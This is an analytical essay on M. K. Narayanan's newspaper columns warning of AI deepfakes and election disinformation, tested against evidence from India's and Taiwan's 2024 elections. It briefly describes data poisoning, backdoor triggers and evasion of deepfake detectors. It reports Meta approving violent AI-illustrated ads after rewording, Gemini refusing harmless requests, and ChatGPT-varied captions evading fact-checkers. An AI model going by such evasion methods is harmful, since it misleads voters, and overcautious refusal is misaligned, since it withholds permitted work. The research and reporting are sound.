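# M. K. Narayanan on deepfakes, AI disinformation and the integrity of elections

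## Who Narayanan is, and the columns and elections in question

M. K. Narayanan is a retired Indian intelligence chief who writes on security for The Hindu, one of India's main English-language newspapers. In columns from 2023 and 2024, he warned that generative AI (AI systems that produce text, images, sound or video) could confuse voters and disrupt democracies. The column that deals most directly with elections, "Many elections, AI's dark dimension", appeared on 18 March 2024. Two days earlier, India's election authority had announced the dates of a general election with close to a billion eligible voters.

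Narayanan joined the Indian Police Service in 1955 and moved four years later to the Intelligence Bureau, India's domestic intelligence agency, where he spent most of his working life. He became its director in 1987, left to head the government's Joint Intelligence Committee for a year, returned as director in 1991 and retired in 1992. In 2004 he rejoined the government as the prime minister's special adviser on internal security. In January 2005, after J. N. Dixit died, he took over as National Security Adviser, the prime minister's senior aide on security and intelligence, and held the post for five years. He played a large part in negotiating India's civil nuclear agreement with the United States. He was in office during the Mumbai terrorist attacks of November 2008 and offered to resign over the failures that led to them, but Prime Minister Manmohan Singh asked him to stay. From 2010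 to 2014 he was governor of West Bengal, a mostly ceremonial position.

Narayanan's authority comes from decades spent assessing threats to the Indian state. He is not an engineer and has never run an election. That background shows in his columns, where he discusses AI alongside sabotage, propaganda and hostile governments, and treats elections as one of several targets.

Narayanan has also had a business interest in the subject. He served as executive chairman of CyQureX, a London-based cyber security company founded in 2017. It is a joint venture between the Hinduja Group, a large Indian conglomerate, and NJK Holding, according to LittleSis' *CyQureX*, an entry in a database of corporate ties. When the Indian IT services company Tech Mahindra announced a partnership with CyQureX, Narayanan said he hoped the alliance would use AI and other technologies to build platforms "to protect businesses,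 critical infrastructure and government". He has since left the post. The author note in the Michael Dukakis Institute's *The Explosion of Digital Uncertainty*, a repost of his 2023 column on AI, describes him as "formerly" executive chairman, but the repost is undated, so it is unclear whether he still held the job when he wrote the column.

Narayanan's tie to CyQureX is worth knowing about, but it probably matters little to what he says about elections. The company sells network security, and nothing in Tech Mahindra's description of its products concerns deepfakes or voting. The tie matters most for passages like the one in the 2023 column where Narayanan writes that the risks rise "in geometrical progression" as companies move their data to the cloud, since those companies are the sort of customer CyQureX wants.

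### The three columns

"The explosion of digital uncertainty" came out in The Hindu on 19 October 2023. Two pages from the same day confirm the date, a blog post on that morning's paper, rufusonline's *Exponential Explosion of Digital Uncertainty* (2023), and a set of study notes on its opinion pages, 99Notes' *Everything You Need To Know About 19 October 2023* (2023). Two recent events prompted the column. The Indian government had just released a report on the opportunities in generative AI, and Hamas had attacked Israel twelve days earlier. Some experts said Israeli intelligence had missed the attack because it relied too heavily on AI. Narayanan argues that AI is making it harder for people to trust what they read and hear, and that few people or governments understand how far this could go.

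In that column, Narayanan explains the idea of cognitive warfare, on which he bases his later warning, though the word "election" does not appear. He defines cognitive warfare as "the art of using technological tools to alter the cognition of human targets", who often don't know that anyone is doing it.

Narayanan's "Many elections, AI's dark dimension" followed on 18 March 2024, eight days after he turned ninety. The election timetable prompted the column. According to the summary in Drishti IAS's *AI* (2024), he argued that parties and voters should not ignore AI, because it could further confuse the electorate, and what did not happen in 2024 might well happen in the next round of elections.

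The third column, "Disinformation, AI and 'cyber chakravyuh'", appeared on 13 August 2024, after India had voted. In the Sanskrit epic the Mahabharata, the chakravyuh is a battle formation, which Jha's *How an AI-powered Chakravyuh can weave intelligent deception tactics* describes as a labyrinth meant to confuse and disorient the enemy. The young warrior Abhimanyu knows how to break into it but not how to get out, and dies inside. Gokulam Seek IAS's *Disinformation, AI and ‘cyber chakravyuh’* describes the "cyber" version as a digital trap with no escape.

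The Paris Olympics had closed two days before, without the major digital attack that security experts had feared. A few weeks earlier, a faulty software update had crashed more than eight million Windows computers worldwide. According to Vajiram & Ravi's *Disinformation, AI and Cyber Chakravyuh* (2024), Narayanan saw the outage as a preview of what a real cyberattack could do, and argued that democracies in particular were under attack from a new source and had to act together. His election example was Taiwan, where fake posts and videos had circulated before the vote of January 2024. Dhyeya IAS's *Disinformation, AI, and the ‘Cyber Chakravyuh’* (2024) gives the same account, in which many people blamed China but Narayanan made the wider point that AI had made disinformation easier to spread and more convincing.

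### A caution about the summaries

Several of the names above belong to coaching sites for India's civil service examination, whose candidates study The Hindu's opinion pages closely. These sites condense a column and add background, statistics and a list of policy proposals, usually without marking which parts are Narayanan's. Anyone who looks up what "Narayanan recommends" is likely to find one of these sites.

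The additions are large. Drishti IAS's piece on the March column lists the seven goals of a voluntary accord that technology companies signed at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, including labels that record where content came from. None of this is in Narayanan's text. For the August column, Drishti IAS's *Strengthening India's Cyber Defence* proposes a rapid response team for viral deepfakes during elections. The idea is sensible, but Vajiram & Ravi, Dhyeya IAS and Gokulam Seek IAS don't mention such a team in their pieces on the same column. Each has its own list of proposals. Dhyeya IAS wants more cyber insurance, and Gokulam Seek IAS wants companies to adopt risk management frameworks for AI.

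If Narayanan had proposed these measures, the lists ought to overlap far more than they do. Vajiram & Ravi, Dhyeya IAS and Next IAS all mention the Taiwanese vote, the Olympics and the Windows failure, so that material is very probably his. The details still need checking, though. Vajiram & Ravi dates the Windows failure to June 2024, but it happened on 19 July.

### The elections of 2024

India's general election fills the 543 elected seats of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, and so decides who governs. The Election Commission of India (ECI), a constitutional body separate from the government of the day, runs both national and state elections. It keeps the electoral rolls, sets the dates and supervises the campaign. From the day it announces the dates, parties and governments come under its Model Code of Conduct, a set of campaign rules on matters such as appeals to religion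 and the use of public money to win votes.

About 970 million people were registered to vote in 2024, too many to vote on one day. The Election Commission of India therefore split the election into seven phases between 19 April and 1 June, moving officials and security forces from one group of constituencies to the next, and counted all the votes on 4 June.

The long calendar has a consequence for anyone worried about fakes. Indian law stops campaigning in a constituency for the last 48 hours before its polls close, so that voters get some quiet. But with seven phases, the campaign is still in full swing somewhere else during most of those quiet periods, and a video on WhatsApp doesn't stop at a constituency boundary. (The calendar also helps the other side a little, since fact-checkers who miss a fake in the first phase may still catch it before the fifth.)

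Some of those fact-checkers had only just started work. In *Year of elections*, Pamposh Raina, who heads the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, describes it as a WhatsApp tipline where the public can send audio or video they suspect is AI-generated. It opened in March 2024, the month of Narayanan's column and less than a month before voting began.

India was one of many countries voting that year. Drishti IAS put the number of others at as many as 50, including Mexico, the United Kingdom and the United States, and DataLEADS, an Indian media organisation, counted over 50. Taiwan had already voted in January. Others had already raised the concern in Narayanan's column. As Raina notes, the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report for 2024 had ranked misinformation and disinformation as the biggest short-term risk. Narayanan's column differed in framing the problem as a security chief would.

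### The terms

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads in order to deceive. Misinformation is false content spread without that intent, such as a doctored clip that a voter thinks is real and forwards to the family group. The same clip can be either, depending on whether the person sharing it means to deceive.

A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. A cheapfake is misleading media made with ordinary editing and no AI, such as a speech with the middle cut out or an old video with a new caption.

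People who work on this define deepfakes differently, which changes the counts. Raina uses "deepfake" only for material that could harm or mislead, which excludes much of what is made with the consent of the person shown. Raina also classes as cheapfakes some videos that pair an AI voice with footage AI has not altered. Under the definition in the previous paragraph, those are deepfakes, because the voice is enough to make someone appear to say something they didn't. A count that finds "few deepfakes" in an election may therefore partly reflect the definition used.

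Deepfakes made with consent are harder to classify. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Indian Election* recounts that in January 2024 Muthuvel Karunanidhi, a former chief minister of the southern state of Tamil Nadu who had died in 2018, appeared by video at a conference of his party's youth wing. His own party staged the appearance, and presumably nobody in the hall thought he was alive. The video is a deepfake in the sense that he seems to say what he never said, but it isn't disinformation, because it deceived no one about who was speaking.

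The two techniques that come up most often are voice cloning and lip-sync video. To clone a voice, a forger feeds recordings of the target into a model that has already learned from many speakers how voices differ. Politicians are easy targets because hours of their speeches are online. The model reduces the target's pitch, tone and accent to a set of numbers, which a speech generator uses to read the forger's text in that voice. A lip-sync video starts from genuine footage. A second model, trained on film of people talking, predicts the mouth shape for each moment of the new audio, then redraws the mouth frame by frame and blends it into the face. The result is convincing largely because the rest of the picture is real. Raina lists blurred lips and altered teeth as signs to look for. Audio alone offers fewer clues, and detection tools sometimes fail on cloned speech, especially when the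 forger has added music or background noise.

Micro-targeting means sending different political messages to small groups of voters, chosen using data about them. A party might promise irrigation to farmers in one district and jobs to young people in the next. Campaigns did this long before generative AI, but somebody had to write and record each version, which limited how many groups they could target separately. Now a politician can record one message and have software reproduce it in a dozen languages, or greet each voter by name. An estimate in Schneier on Security puts Indian parties' spending on AI-generated content they had authorised for such targeted messages at about $50 million in the 2024 campaign. Micro-targeting need not involve any falsehood, but the worry is that opponents and journalists may never see, and so never correct, a message that only a few hundred people receive.

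Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches human abilities across most tasks, but Narayanan uses the term loosely. In the 2023 column reposted by the Michael Dukakis Institute, he calls the dawn of AGI "impending", then a few paragraphs later writes that AGI "today" seems to imitate human reasoning. He also says it can flood a country with fake content and mimic familiar voices, which the generative AI of 2023 could already do. When he writes about AGI and elections, it is often safer to read "generative AI" and ask whether the point still stands.

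## How Narayanan expected AI to disrupt an election

Narayanan never sets out his argument step by step, and its parts lie in two different columns. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. Generative AI makes falsehoods cheaper to produce and more realistic.
2. Because they are cheap, people make more of them.
3. Micro-targeting carries them to the voters they are most likely to sway.
4. Voters who meet a lot of convincing falsehoods become confused about what is true.
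5. Confused voters stop trusting what they read and hear, whether it is true or not.

The eventual loss of trust was already in Narayanan's October 2023 column. In March 2024 he added deepfakes, micro-targeting and an actual election that they could disrupt.

### Cognitive warfare and "truth decay"

In the 2023 column, Narayanan describes cognitive warfare as an attack on a whole society and ranks it alongside war at sea, in the air and in space. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute repost, its techniques aim at "destabilizing institutions, especially governments" and at manipulating the news media, and could cause a loss of trust and of the ability to govern.

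That ranking went further than military doctrine did. A NATO innovation team suggested in 2020 that the alliance consider a "Human Domain" as a sixth domain of operations. But according to *Cognitive Warfare*, a later report from NATO's chief scientist, cognition still does not have the same status as land, sea, air, space and cyber. *Cognitive Warfare* is close to Narayanan on the idea itself, and also describes attackers changing behaviour by influencing how people think. It adds that they often want chaos, may not target a particular audience, and may not know how behaviour will change.

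Narayanan's chain includes both micro-targeting and chaos, and the difference matters in an election. Micro-targeting helps someone win a seat by moving particular voters in a particular direction, while someone who wants chaos mostly needs volume. Either can happen without the other. A campaign could target voters very precisely and confuse hardly anyone, or a large volume of rubbish could irritate everybody without shifting any seats.

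The language of warfare also implies an enemy, and in 2023 Narayanan named "powerful non-state actors". In India, though, political parties were best placed to make political fakes, and "warfare" is an odd word for a party talking to its own voters, even when it lies to them. Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws*, published before voting began, describes parties already using AI for speeches in many languages, personalised video messages and lifelike videos of dead leaders. Much of the country's older misinformation also came from inside the parties.

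Narayanan also borrows the idea of "truth decay", which he puts in quotation marks without giving a source. The phrase is best known from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. *Truth Decay* (Kavanagh and Rich, 2018) uses it for four trends in American public life: growing disagreement about facts, a blurring of the line between opinion and fact, a growing volume of opinion relative to fact, and falling trust in sources that people used to respect. It traces them to four causes: biases in human thinking, changes in the media, schools with too little time to teach critical thinking, and polarisation. Disinformation is one of the media changes.

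Narayanan uses the phrase more narrowly, for what happens when people manipulate information and AI drives much of the change. This difference makes his forecast about mistrust harder to test. Kavanagh and Rich found that trust in institutions had already fallen further than in the earlier periods they studied, the 1890s, 1920s and 1960s, and they published years before anyone could clone a politician's voice on a laptop. If Indian voters trust the news less in 2026 than in 2023, AI is only one possible cause.

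In 2023 Narayanan expected a future AGI to break down trust in "what is said, read, or heard" by imitating voices. Five months later he warned about an election due to start within weeks.

### The forecasts and the qualifications

Four of the predictions in the March column are specific enough to check later:

- Disinformation would overwhelm voters in 2024.
- Hyper-realistic deepfakes and micro-targeting would reach new heights.
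- Voters would grow more mistrustful.
- What did not happen in 2024 might happen in the next round of elections.

Some of these predictions are much easier to get right than others. Convincing deepfakes barely existed during India's previous general election, in 2019, so almost any use of them in 2024 would count as a new height. A new height also doesn't have to mean harm. *Indian Election Was Awash in Deepfakes*, an assessment written after the vote, called AI a net positive for democracy.

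"Overwhelm" is a far stronger claim. A fair test would check whether fakes arrived faster than journalists and fact-checkers could deal with them, and whether large numbers of voters lost track of basic facts about the candidates as a result. Testing the claim about mistrust would call for surveys from before and after the vote, plus some reason to attribute the difference to AI. The forecast about the next round can never be fully disproved, because there is always another election, but it becomes less alarming each time an election passes without disruption.

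Narayanan qualifies these forecasts in two ways. He writes that "panic is not warranted", and he suggests that 2024 might turn out milder than people feared because campaigns had not had time to fine-tune AI models. Fine-tuning means training a model further for one job after its general training. A party might fine-tune a model on its leader's old speeches, for example, or on records of which messages had worked on which voters.

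Narayanan seems to have thought that serious AI disruption of elections was probably still ahead, that some of it would arrive in the year he was writing, and that we should prepare. He also called for checks and balances. His view is more moderate than the word "overwhelm" suggests on its own, and harder to prove wrong.

### Where the reasoning strains

Narayanan treats it as close to certain that disinformation would overwhelm voters. But if campaigns lacked the time to get ready to use the technology properly, it is unclear why he expects it to have that effect in the same campaign.

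Narayanan's position is partly defensible. Producing falsehoods in bulk takes no fine-tuning, since an ordinary chatbot can write a hundred versions of a rumour in an afternoon, but matching messages precisely to small groups of voters may require it. On that reading, 2024 would bring large numbers of crude falsehoods, and precise targeting would come at the next election. Yet Narayanan also forecast that micro-targeting would reach new heights in 2024, even though the shortage of time should have limited it.

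The claim about time is doubtful. Cloning a politician's voice with a ready-made model takes no fine-tuning. By the time the column appeared, Karunanidhi's party had already put its dead leader on screen. *Indian Election Was Awash in Deepfakes* describes how young companies such as The Indian Deepfaker, which first served the entertainment industry, moved quickly to meet demand from campaigns. A party with no engineers of its own could hire one of these companies. Time may have been too short for more ambitious projects, such as a model trained on a party's voter data, but that was a weak reason to expect few deepfakes.

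Narayanan also moves from the arrival of new propaganda techniques to the "inevitability" of deepfakes without giving an argument. Predicting that deepfakes would appear was safe because they already had. But to predict that they would disrupt the election, he also needed to explain how a video would end up changing votes, and he doesn't. Nobody had good evidence on this at the time. Gilles Verniers, a political scientist interviewed by the Reuters Institute, pointed out that social scientists were not yet measuring how deepfakes affected the campaign.

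Making falsehoods cheaper to produce does not necessarily make the problem bigger. Lower costs matter most where cost was the obstacle, and India already had plenty of political falsehood before AI. The Reuters Institute recounts how, when the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi set out on a walk across the country, a video spread that seemed to show him enjoying a sexually explicit song. Someone had laid a song from a Bollywood film over the footage, which makes the video a cheapfake. The Reuters Institute also cites BBC research from 2018 on why people pass on false stories in India, Kenya and Nigeria, which found that some cared less about facts than about bolstering national identity. If that is a large part of the motive, more realistic fakes make less difference than one might think, because those people were not checking the facts anyway.

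Delivery is another obstacle, because software that writes a message for 300 farmers does not supply their phone numbers or a neighbour they trust to forward it. India's 400 million WhatsApp users make delivery easier, but Verniers stressed that technology had not replaced people on the ground, and put the number of volunteers working for the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) in 2019 at nearly 900,000. So AI targeting probably helps a party that already has the organisation to use it more than it helps an outsider hoping to spread chaos.

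Confusion can also turn into mistrust. A voter who believes nothing is harder to fool with the next fake than one who believes a fake, but mistrust can harm an election too, in a different way from false belief. General suspicion mainly helps politicians with something to deny, because once people know that fakes exist, a politician can dismiss genuine footage as fake. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend.

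Tamil Nadu had already seen an example in 2023, when K. Annamalai, a BJP politician, released two audio clips in which a state minister, P. Thiagarajan, seemed to accuse members of his own party of corruption. Thiagarajan said that AI had fabricated them. The news site Rest of World asked three experts to analyze the clips, and they concluded that someone might have tampered with the first but that the second was authentic. This supports Narayanan's worry about trust better than any successful fake would. It also shows that a denial can do damage without large numbers of fakes, as long as it sounds possible.

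### The Pew survey on authoritarian rule

Narayanan also cites a Pew survey on support for authoritarian rule, though he doubts its reliability. He almost certainly means the one that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published on 28 February 2024, less than three weeks before his column. According to Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), 85% of Indians supported an authoritarian system, the highest share in the 24 countries surveyed. The median was 31%, and Sweden had the lowest share, at 8%.

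Pew counted people as supporters if they said it was a good way to govern to have a strong leader who can decide "without interference from parliament or the courts", to have military rule, or both. Pew Research Center's *Attitudes toward different types of government systems* (2024) explains that Pew asked about five systems, including representative democracy, direct democracy and rule by experts. People could approve of as many as they liked, so they could support one of these two systems and democracy as well.

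Many Indians approved of both authoritarian and democratic systems. ThePrint's *3 survey results that tell us what Indians think about democracy*, by the political scientist Hilal Ahmed, reports 67% support for rule by a strong leader, 72% for military rule, over 70% for representative democracy and 80% for direct democracy. If 85% approved of at least one authoritarian system and at least 70% approved of representative democracy, then at least 55% must have approved of both. The 85% therefore can't be the share of Indians who would give up elections. When Pew asked an open question about how to improve democracy, Greece, Israel and Spain were the only countries where the share of people who suggested replacing it with something undemocratic reached 1%.

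The survey's fieldwork looks ordinary. Interviewers spoke face to face with over 2,000 adults. The Hindu, in its article on the results, reported that the survey ran from 25 March to 11 May 2023 and left out the north-eastern states and two island territories. Those gaps cannot account for a figure as high as 85%.

Ahmed questions what the answers mean. He argues that Indian voters have long wanted decisive leaders without wanting to get rid of parliament, and that approval of military rule partly reflects trust in the army. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain everything. The question explicitly mentioned parliament and the courts, and support has grown from the 55% for a strong leader and 53% for military rule reported in Pew Research Center (2017). Over the same six years, the share calling representative democracy a "very good" system fell from 44% to 36%.

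The Pew survey adds little to the case about AI. Pew did not ask respondents about deepfakes, or whether they could tell a true story from a false one, and wanting a strong leader does not make someone easier to deceive. At most, the survey suggests that Indian democracy might have less public support if an election went badly wrong. Narayanan was right not to rely on the survey's findings.

### AI as an unreliable machine

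The dangers described so far come from AI working well, but in the March column Narayanan also warns about AI working badly. He cites hallucination, the tendency of a language model to produce false statements that read as fluently as true ones. This happens because the model learns to continue text in a likely way, and a likely sentence can be wrong. He also mentions the controversy over Google's chatbot Gemini, which was only weeks old at the time.

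One of the two controversies concerned pictures. Early in February 2024 Google let Gemini generate images of people, then switched the feature off three weeks later. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained on Google's behalf that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not always return one ethnicity. It had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as those for particular historical settings. The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some of the responses were "completely unacceptable", in a note quoted by Michigan Public (2024).

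The other controversy, in India, began when a user asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. According to the Reuters Institute, Gemini replied that he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist". Similar questions about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reportedly got no clear answer. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for information technology, said the answer about Modi broke India's IT rules and criminal law. Google said that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on political topics, and within weeks it restricted which election questions the chatbot would answer in India.

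The two episodes show how much a company's choices shape what its chatbot tells people about politics, which is arguably a more lasting concern for elections than hallucination. Neither episode is a clean case of hallucination. The pictures went wrong because of an adjustment that Google made deliberately but didn't test enough, and the complaint about the Modi answer was mainly that Gemini treated one leader differently from others.

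Narayanan then turns to data poisoning, backdoors and evasion, and here the column needs correcting. He presents them as capabilities that AI systems develop. They are attacks that people carry out on AI systems, as the definitions in Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US standards agency NIST, make clear:

- In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters some of the material from which a model learns, so that it learns the wrong thing.
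- In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains a hidden trigger into the model, such as a small white square in an image, and the model misbehaves whenever the trigger appears.
- In evasion, the attacker leaves the model alone and alters what it is shown, as when small changes to a stop sign make a car's software read it as a speed limit.

The mistake affects what one would do about the problem. If AI systems grew these abilities by themselves, the answer would be to restrain the systems. Since people do this to them, the answer is to protect the training data and test the model against hostile inputs. Vassilev and colleagues also keep such attacks apart from ordinary inaccuracy, which needs no attacker at all, whereas Narayanan runs the two together. (He had the roles the right way round in 2023, when he repeated the view of some experts that Hamas had fooled Israel's AI by distorting the information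 that went into it.)

Little of this affects voters. A chatbot that hallucinates might give someone the wrong polling date, which is a real but small harm. A propagandist doesn't mind if the model gets its facts wrong, since the aim is to produce something false. Evasion comes closest to the main argument, because deepfake detectors are AI models too, and a forger can alter a clip until a detector passes it as genuine. Poisoning could matter if someone put propaganda online for chatbots to learn from, since developers train them on so much internet text. Narayanan does not develop either case.

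His remarks on reliability also describe the chatbots of early 2024. The chatbots voters use in late 2026 are far more capable, so new measurements are needed of how often they get election questions wrong.

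## What deepfakes did in the elections of 2024 and after

Several groups tried to count AI disinformation during India's 2024 election. They used different methods, and each found that AI accounted for a small share of the falsehoods in circulation.

BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, checked 258 election claims in English, Hindi and Bangla between 1 March and 31 May. Jacob (2024) counted twelve that involved AI in *2024 Elections Report*, just under 5% of the total. Three were deepfake videos and nine were voice clones. Another 111 claims passed off old or unrelated footage as recent, and 53 used cropped or doctored material. Logically Facts (2024), another fact-checking organisation, also found that cheapfakes, edited videos and old footage dominated the 224 claims it debunked between February and early June. Project Shakti, a large fact-checking collaboration, found that 2% of what it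 checked was AI-generated, according to the Forum on Information and Democracy's *Decryptage Analysis Deepfakes during Elections* (2024).

Fact-checkers choose what to check, so these figures don't measure what voters saw. Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard came closer with a study of WhatsApp, described in Nature in June 2024. They asked nearly 500 people in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, to donate messages from their WhatsApp groups, which produced about two million messages from August to October 2023. They examined by hand all 1,858 that WhatsApp had marked "forwarded many times" and found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen, or about 1%. One example was a set of pictures of a gleaming railway station, supposedly in the holy city of Ayodhya.

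The 1% figure has two weaknesses. It excludes audio, and voice clones were the most common AI fakes in BOOM's count. It also dates from months before the general election, although Garimella and Chauchard kept monitoring and reported no significant spike during the campaign.

The Deepfakes Analysis Unit's tipline should have attracted more AI-generated material than any of these, since it asked the public for suspected AI. It received hundreds of audio and video files, mostly video. If at least three detection tools pointed to AI, the unit sent the file to outside forensic experts. Raina nevertheless reports fewer deepfakes than videos with synthetic sound. Interaksyon's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India* also cites Raina as saying that simple methods accounted for most of the manipulation. However, a tipline misses fakes so convincing that nobody suspects them.

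Some people had expected more deepfakes than appeared. Mayank Vatsa, whose department at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur built a deepfake detector, had prepared for 50,000 to 100,000. Jacob reports that the detector processed 800 to 1,000 over three months.

The fake that caused the most trouble may not have involved AI. It was a video in which the home minister, Amit Shah, seemed to promise to end job and education quotas for disadvantaged castes. Shah blamed AI, and police arrested opposition party workers. BOOM found that someone had doctored an old speech in which Shah promised to scrap a quota for Muslims in one state. It classified the video as edited footage, separately from its AI cases.

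Even so, Garimella told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that 40% of the viral content people in India were forwarding had already been fact-checked many times. If "overwhelm" means that corrections fail to catch up with lies, there is a decent case that this happened, though mostly with old videos and false captions.

### The advertisements that Meta approved

During the campaign, the group Ekō and India Civil Watch International tested what a propagandist could get past Meta, Facebook's owner, by submitting 22 advertisements between 8 and 13 May. Each paired inflammatory text in one of five languages with an image from an ordinary AI generator. Some called for the burning of Muslims, and one demanded the execution of a prominent politician. According to Ekō's *As India election underway, Meta approves series of violent, inflammatory, Islamophobic AI-generated* (2024),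 Meta approved 14 of them within 24 hours. It rejected five for hate speech or incitement and three because the accounts lacked authorisation for political advertising.

The researchers used new accounts set up outside India and scheduled the advertisements for the 48-hour quiet period before voting. When Meta rejected one, they could sometimes get it approved in under twelve hours by changing a few words or swapping the image.

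They withdrew all 14 before anyone saw them, so the test cannot show any effect on voters. It also covers only Meta's first check. In *Meta approved political ads inciting violence in India*, a spokesperson told Storyboard18 that Meta also reviews ads after they go live, and could not comment on ones that had been deleted. That is a fair point about the method, but catching calls to burn people should not depend on a second check. The AI pictures were the less important part of the failure, because the text alone broke Meta's rules.

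### Authorised fakes and the money behind them

The forecast that deepfakes and micro-targeting would reach new heights came true, though mostly through politicians faking themselves.

The usual evidence is the US$50 million that parties supposedly spent on authorised AI content. This figure is uncertain because nobody seems to have added up the actual bills. Shukla (2024), in *The Era of AI-Generated Election Campaigning is Underway in India*, published on 24 May during voting, wrote that parties "are estimated to spend" over $50 million that year. By June, Shukla and the security expert Bruce Schneier were writing that parties had spent it. In September, Gupta and Mathews (2024), in *India’s Experiments With AI in the 2024 Elections*, again called it a projection. Even if the figure is right, it is about 0.3% of the $16 billion that the Centre for Media Studies, an Indian non-profit, expected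 the whole election to cost.

The evidence of what the money bought is better. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, the founder of The Indian Deepfaker, told Shukla that a face swap used to take seven days but now took under three minutes and cost less than $5. Parties sent voters personalised videos about the government benefits they had received, and rang voters with a cloned voice that could hold a conversation about local problems.

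Campaigns also used deepfakes of dead leaders. Senthil Nayagam, whose company made the Karunanidhi video, said that it was made for a private book launch before it went viral. A month after Karunanidhi's appearance at the youth conference, a rival party in Tamil Nadu posted a minute of audio in the voice of Jayaram Jayalalithaa, another former chief minister, who died in 2016. In the audio, she appeared to ask people to support her successor. Listeners presumably knew that she was dead, but the audio went further than a tribute because she never gave that endorsement, and only her party could say whether she would have.

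In Schneier on Security, Shukla and Schneier conclude that campaigns used AI constructively for the most part. They cite speeches by Modi that AI translated into eight languages and memes that parties made of each other, and Modi himself shared an AI video of him dancing. Their essay reviews examples but doesn't count them, so "for the most part" is a judgement. Some of the examples look less benign. A voter who answers an AI call and thinks the local representative is speaking has been deceived, even if the representative approved the call.

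The essay also suggests that the BJP's unexpected loss of its majority highlights AI's potential to help democracy, but the result alone doesn't show this. Both sides used AI, and the BJP could have lost seats because of AI, despite it or for unrelated reasons. No study of the campaign compared how people voted after seeing AI content with how similar people voted without seeing it.

### Why so few campaigns tried to deceive

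For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) held 55 interviews with 72 people, 35 in Taiwan around its January 2024 election and 37 in India just after its election results. In Taiwan they spoke to "defenders" such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. In India they also interviewed people who made AI-generated content, including influencers, political consultants and the founders of AI companies.

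They sorted portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI was obvious and whether the portrayal was flattering:

| | AI obvious | AI hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Flattering** | Soft fake, such as Modi in religious imagery | Auth fake, such as a speech dubbed into other languages with the candidate's approval |
| **Hostile** | Deep roast, such as opposition leaders' faces in a Bollywood scene | Deepfake, such as a speech altered to add a controversial remark |

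They define "deepfake" more narrowly than usual, and they found few. Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade, which did not require fooling anyone. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, had made a candidate's image deliberately cartoonish and said that people who understood the narrative "do not care whether the image is real". Some audiences do seem to think this way. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of comments on political posts about Sudan, needed a separate label for people who thought it did not matter whether footage was fake.

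Creators also feared getting caught. Jadoun began adding visible watermarks after a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused a national scandal. Balram Vishwakarma, who runs a marketing firm, said that the industry was small and that he would lose work if word got out that he had done anything shady.

Narayanan thought that 2024 might be mild because campaigns lacked time to prepare their models. Vatsa pointed to a lack of good tools for Indian languages. If technical obstacles like these were the main ones, deception should rise in later elections as the tools improve. Daepp and colleagues argue that fear of the law and of a ruined reputation held people back. Those fears could persist even as the software improves. Their best argument is that sexual deepfakes and scam advertisements, made with the same technology, spread widely in both places, and the people behind them had no reputation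 to protect.

Interviews alone are weak evidence for any of this. A consultant talking to researchers from Microsoft has an incentive to sound honest, and many of the Indian interviewees could choose to be named. The team interviewed no creators in Taiwan. The interviews were also less reassuring about uses of AI that don't depict politicians. One influencer said ChatGPT varied captions enough to keep fact-checkers from noticing a paid campaign, and consultants tailored videos to viewers' caste and occupation. Such tailoring is the micro-targeting Narayanan predicted, but nobody knows how much of it there was.

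### Taiwan

Narayanan's idea of cognitive warfare fits Taiwan better, because legal risk and reputation do little to restrain an anonymous account run from another country. According to Vajiram & Ravi's summary of his August 2024 column, fake posts and videos before Taiwan's vote caused widespread confusion.

Fakes did circulate during Taiwan's election. *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* (2024), published in The Strategist five days after the vote, describes two networks that researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) linked to China. The first promoted a 318-page "secret history" accusing the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen, of corruption and promiscuity. Its YouTube channels posted at least 490 videos about the document in a week, some with AI-generated presenters. The second spread supposedly leaked government papers and a forged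 DNA test meant to show that the ruling party's candidate, Lai Ching-te, had an illegitimate child. Fake accounts mentioned the supposed child nearly 20,000 times, including over 13,000 times on the day before the election.

ASPI judged that all this probably had minimal impact, and gave most of the credit to Taiwan's civic groups. Lai won, but his party lost its legislative majority, which ASPI thought had more to do with the cost of living and discontent with domestic policy. ASPI also said the effect was hard to assess and that better public opinion research would help. So Narayanan's account is accurate about the volume of fakes, but ASPI's findings don't support the idea that voters were widely confused.

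The evidence also gives only partial support to his wider point that AI makes such material easier to spread, whoever is behind it. AI presenters let one network produce hundreds of videos quickly, but the forged DNA test got attention without them, through a hacking forum, a network of fake accounts and a newspaper.

Winning may not have been the only aim. FPRI's *Inside China's Cognitive Warfare Playbook Against Taiwan* (2026), from an American foreign policy institute, argues that Chinese-controlled bots care less about selling one story than about dividing Taiwanese people from their government. If so, an election result is a poor measure of success, and one would have to look at trust. (Some accounts in the second network also posed as Indians and attacked the BJP over unrest in the state of Manipur, so Narayanan's worry about outside interference in India had some basis.)

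### Mistrust and the liar's dividend

Narayanan's forecast of growing mistrust is the hardest of the four to check, but there is some evidence of one way a party can try to benefit from mistrust. An Indian party asked a deepfake maker to make a real video look fake. Once a visibly doctored version is circulating, the party can call the video a deepfake and hope that people dismiss the original too.

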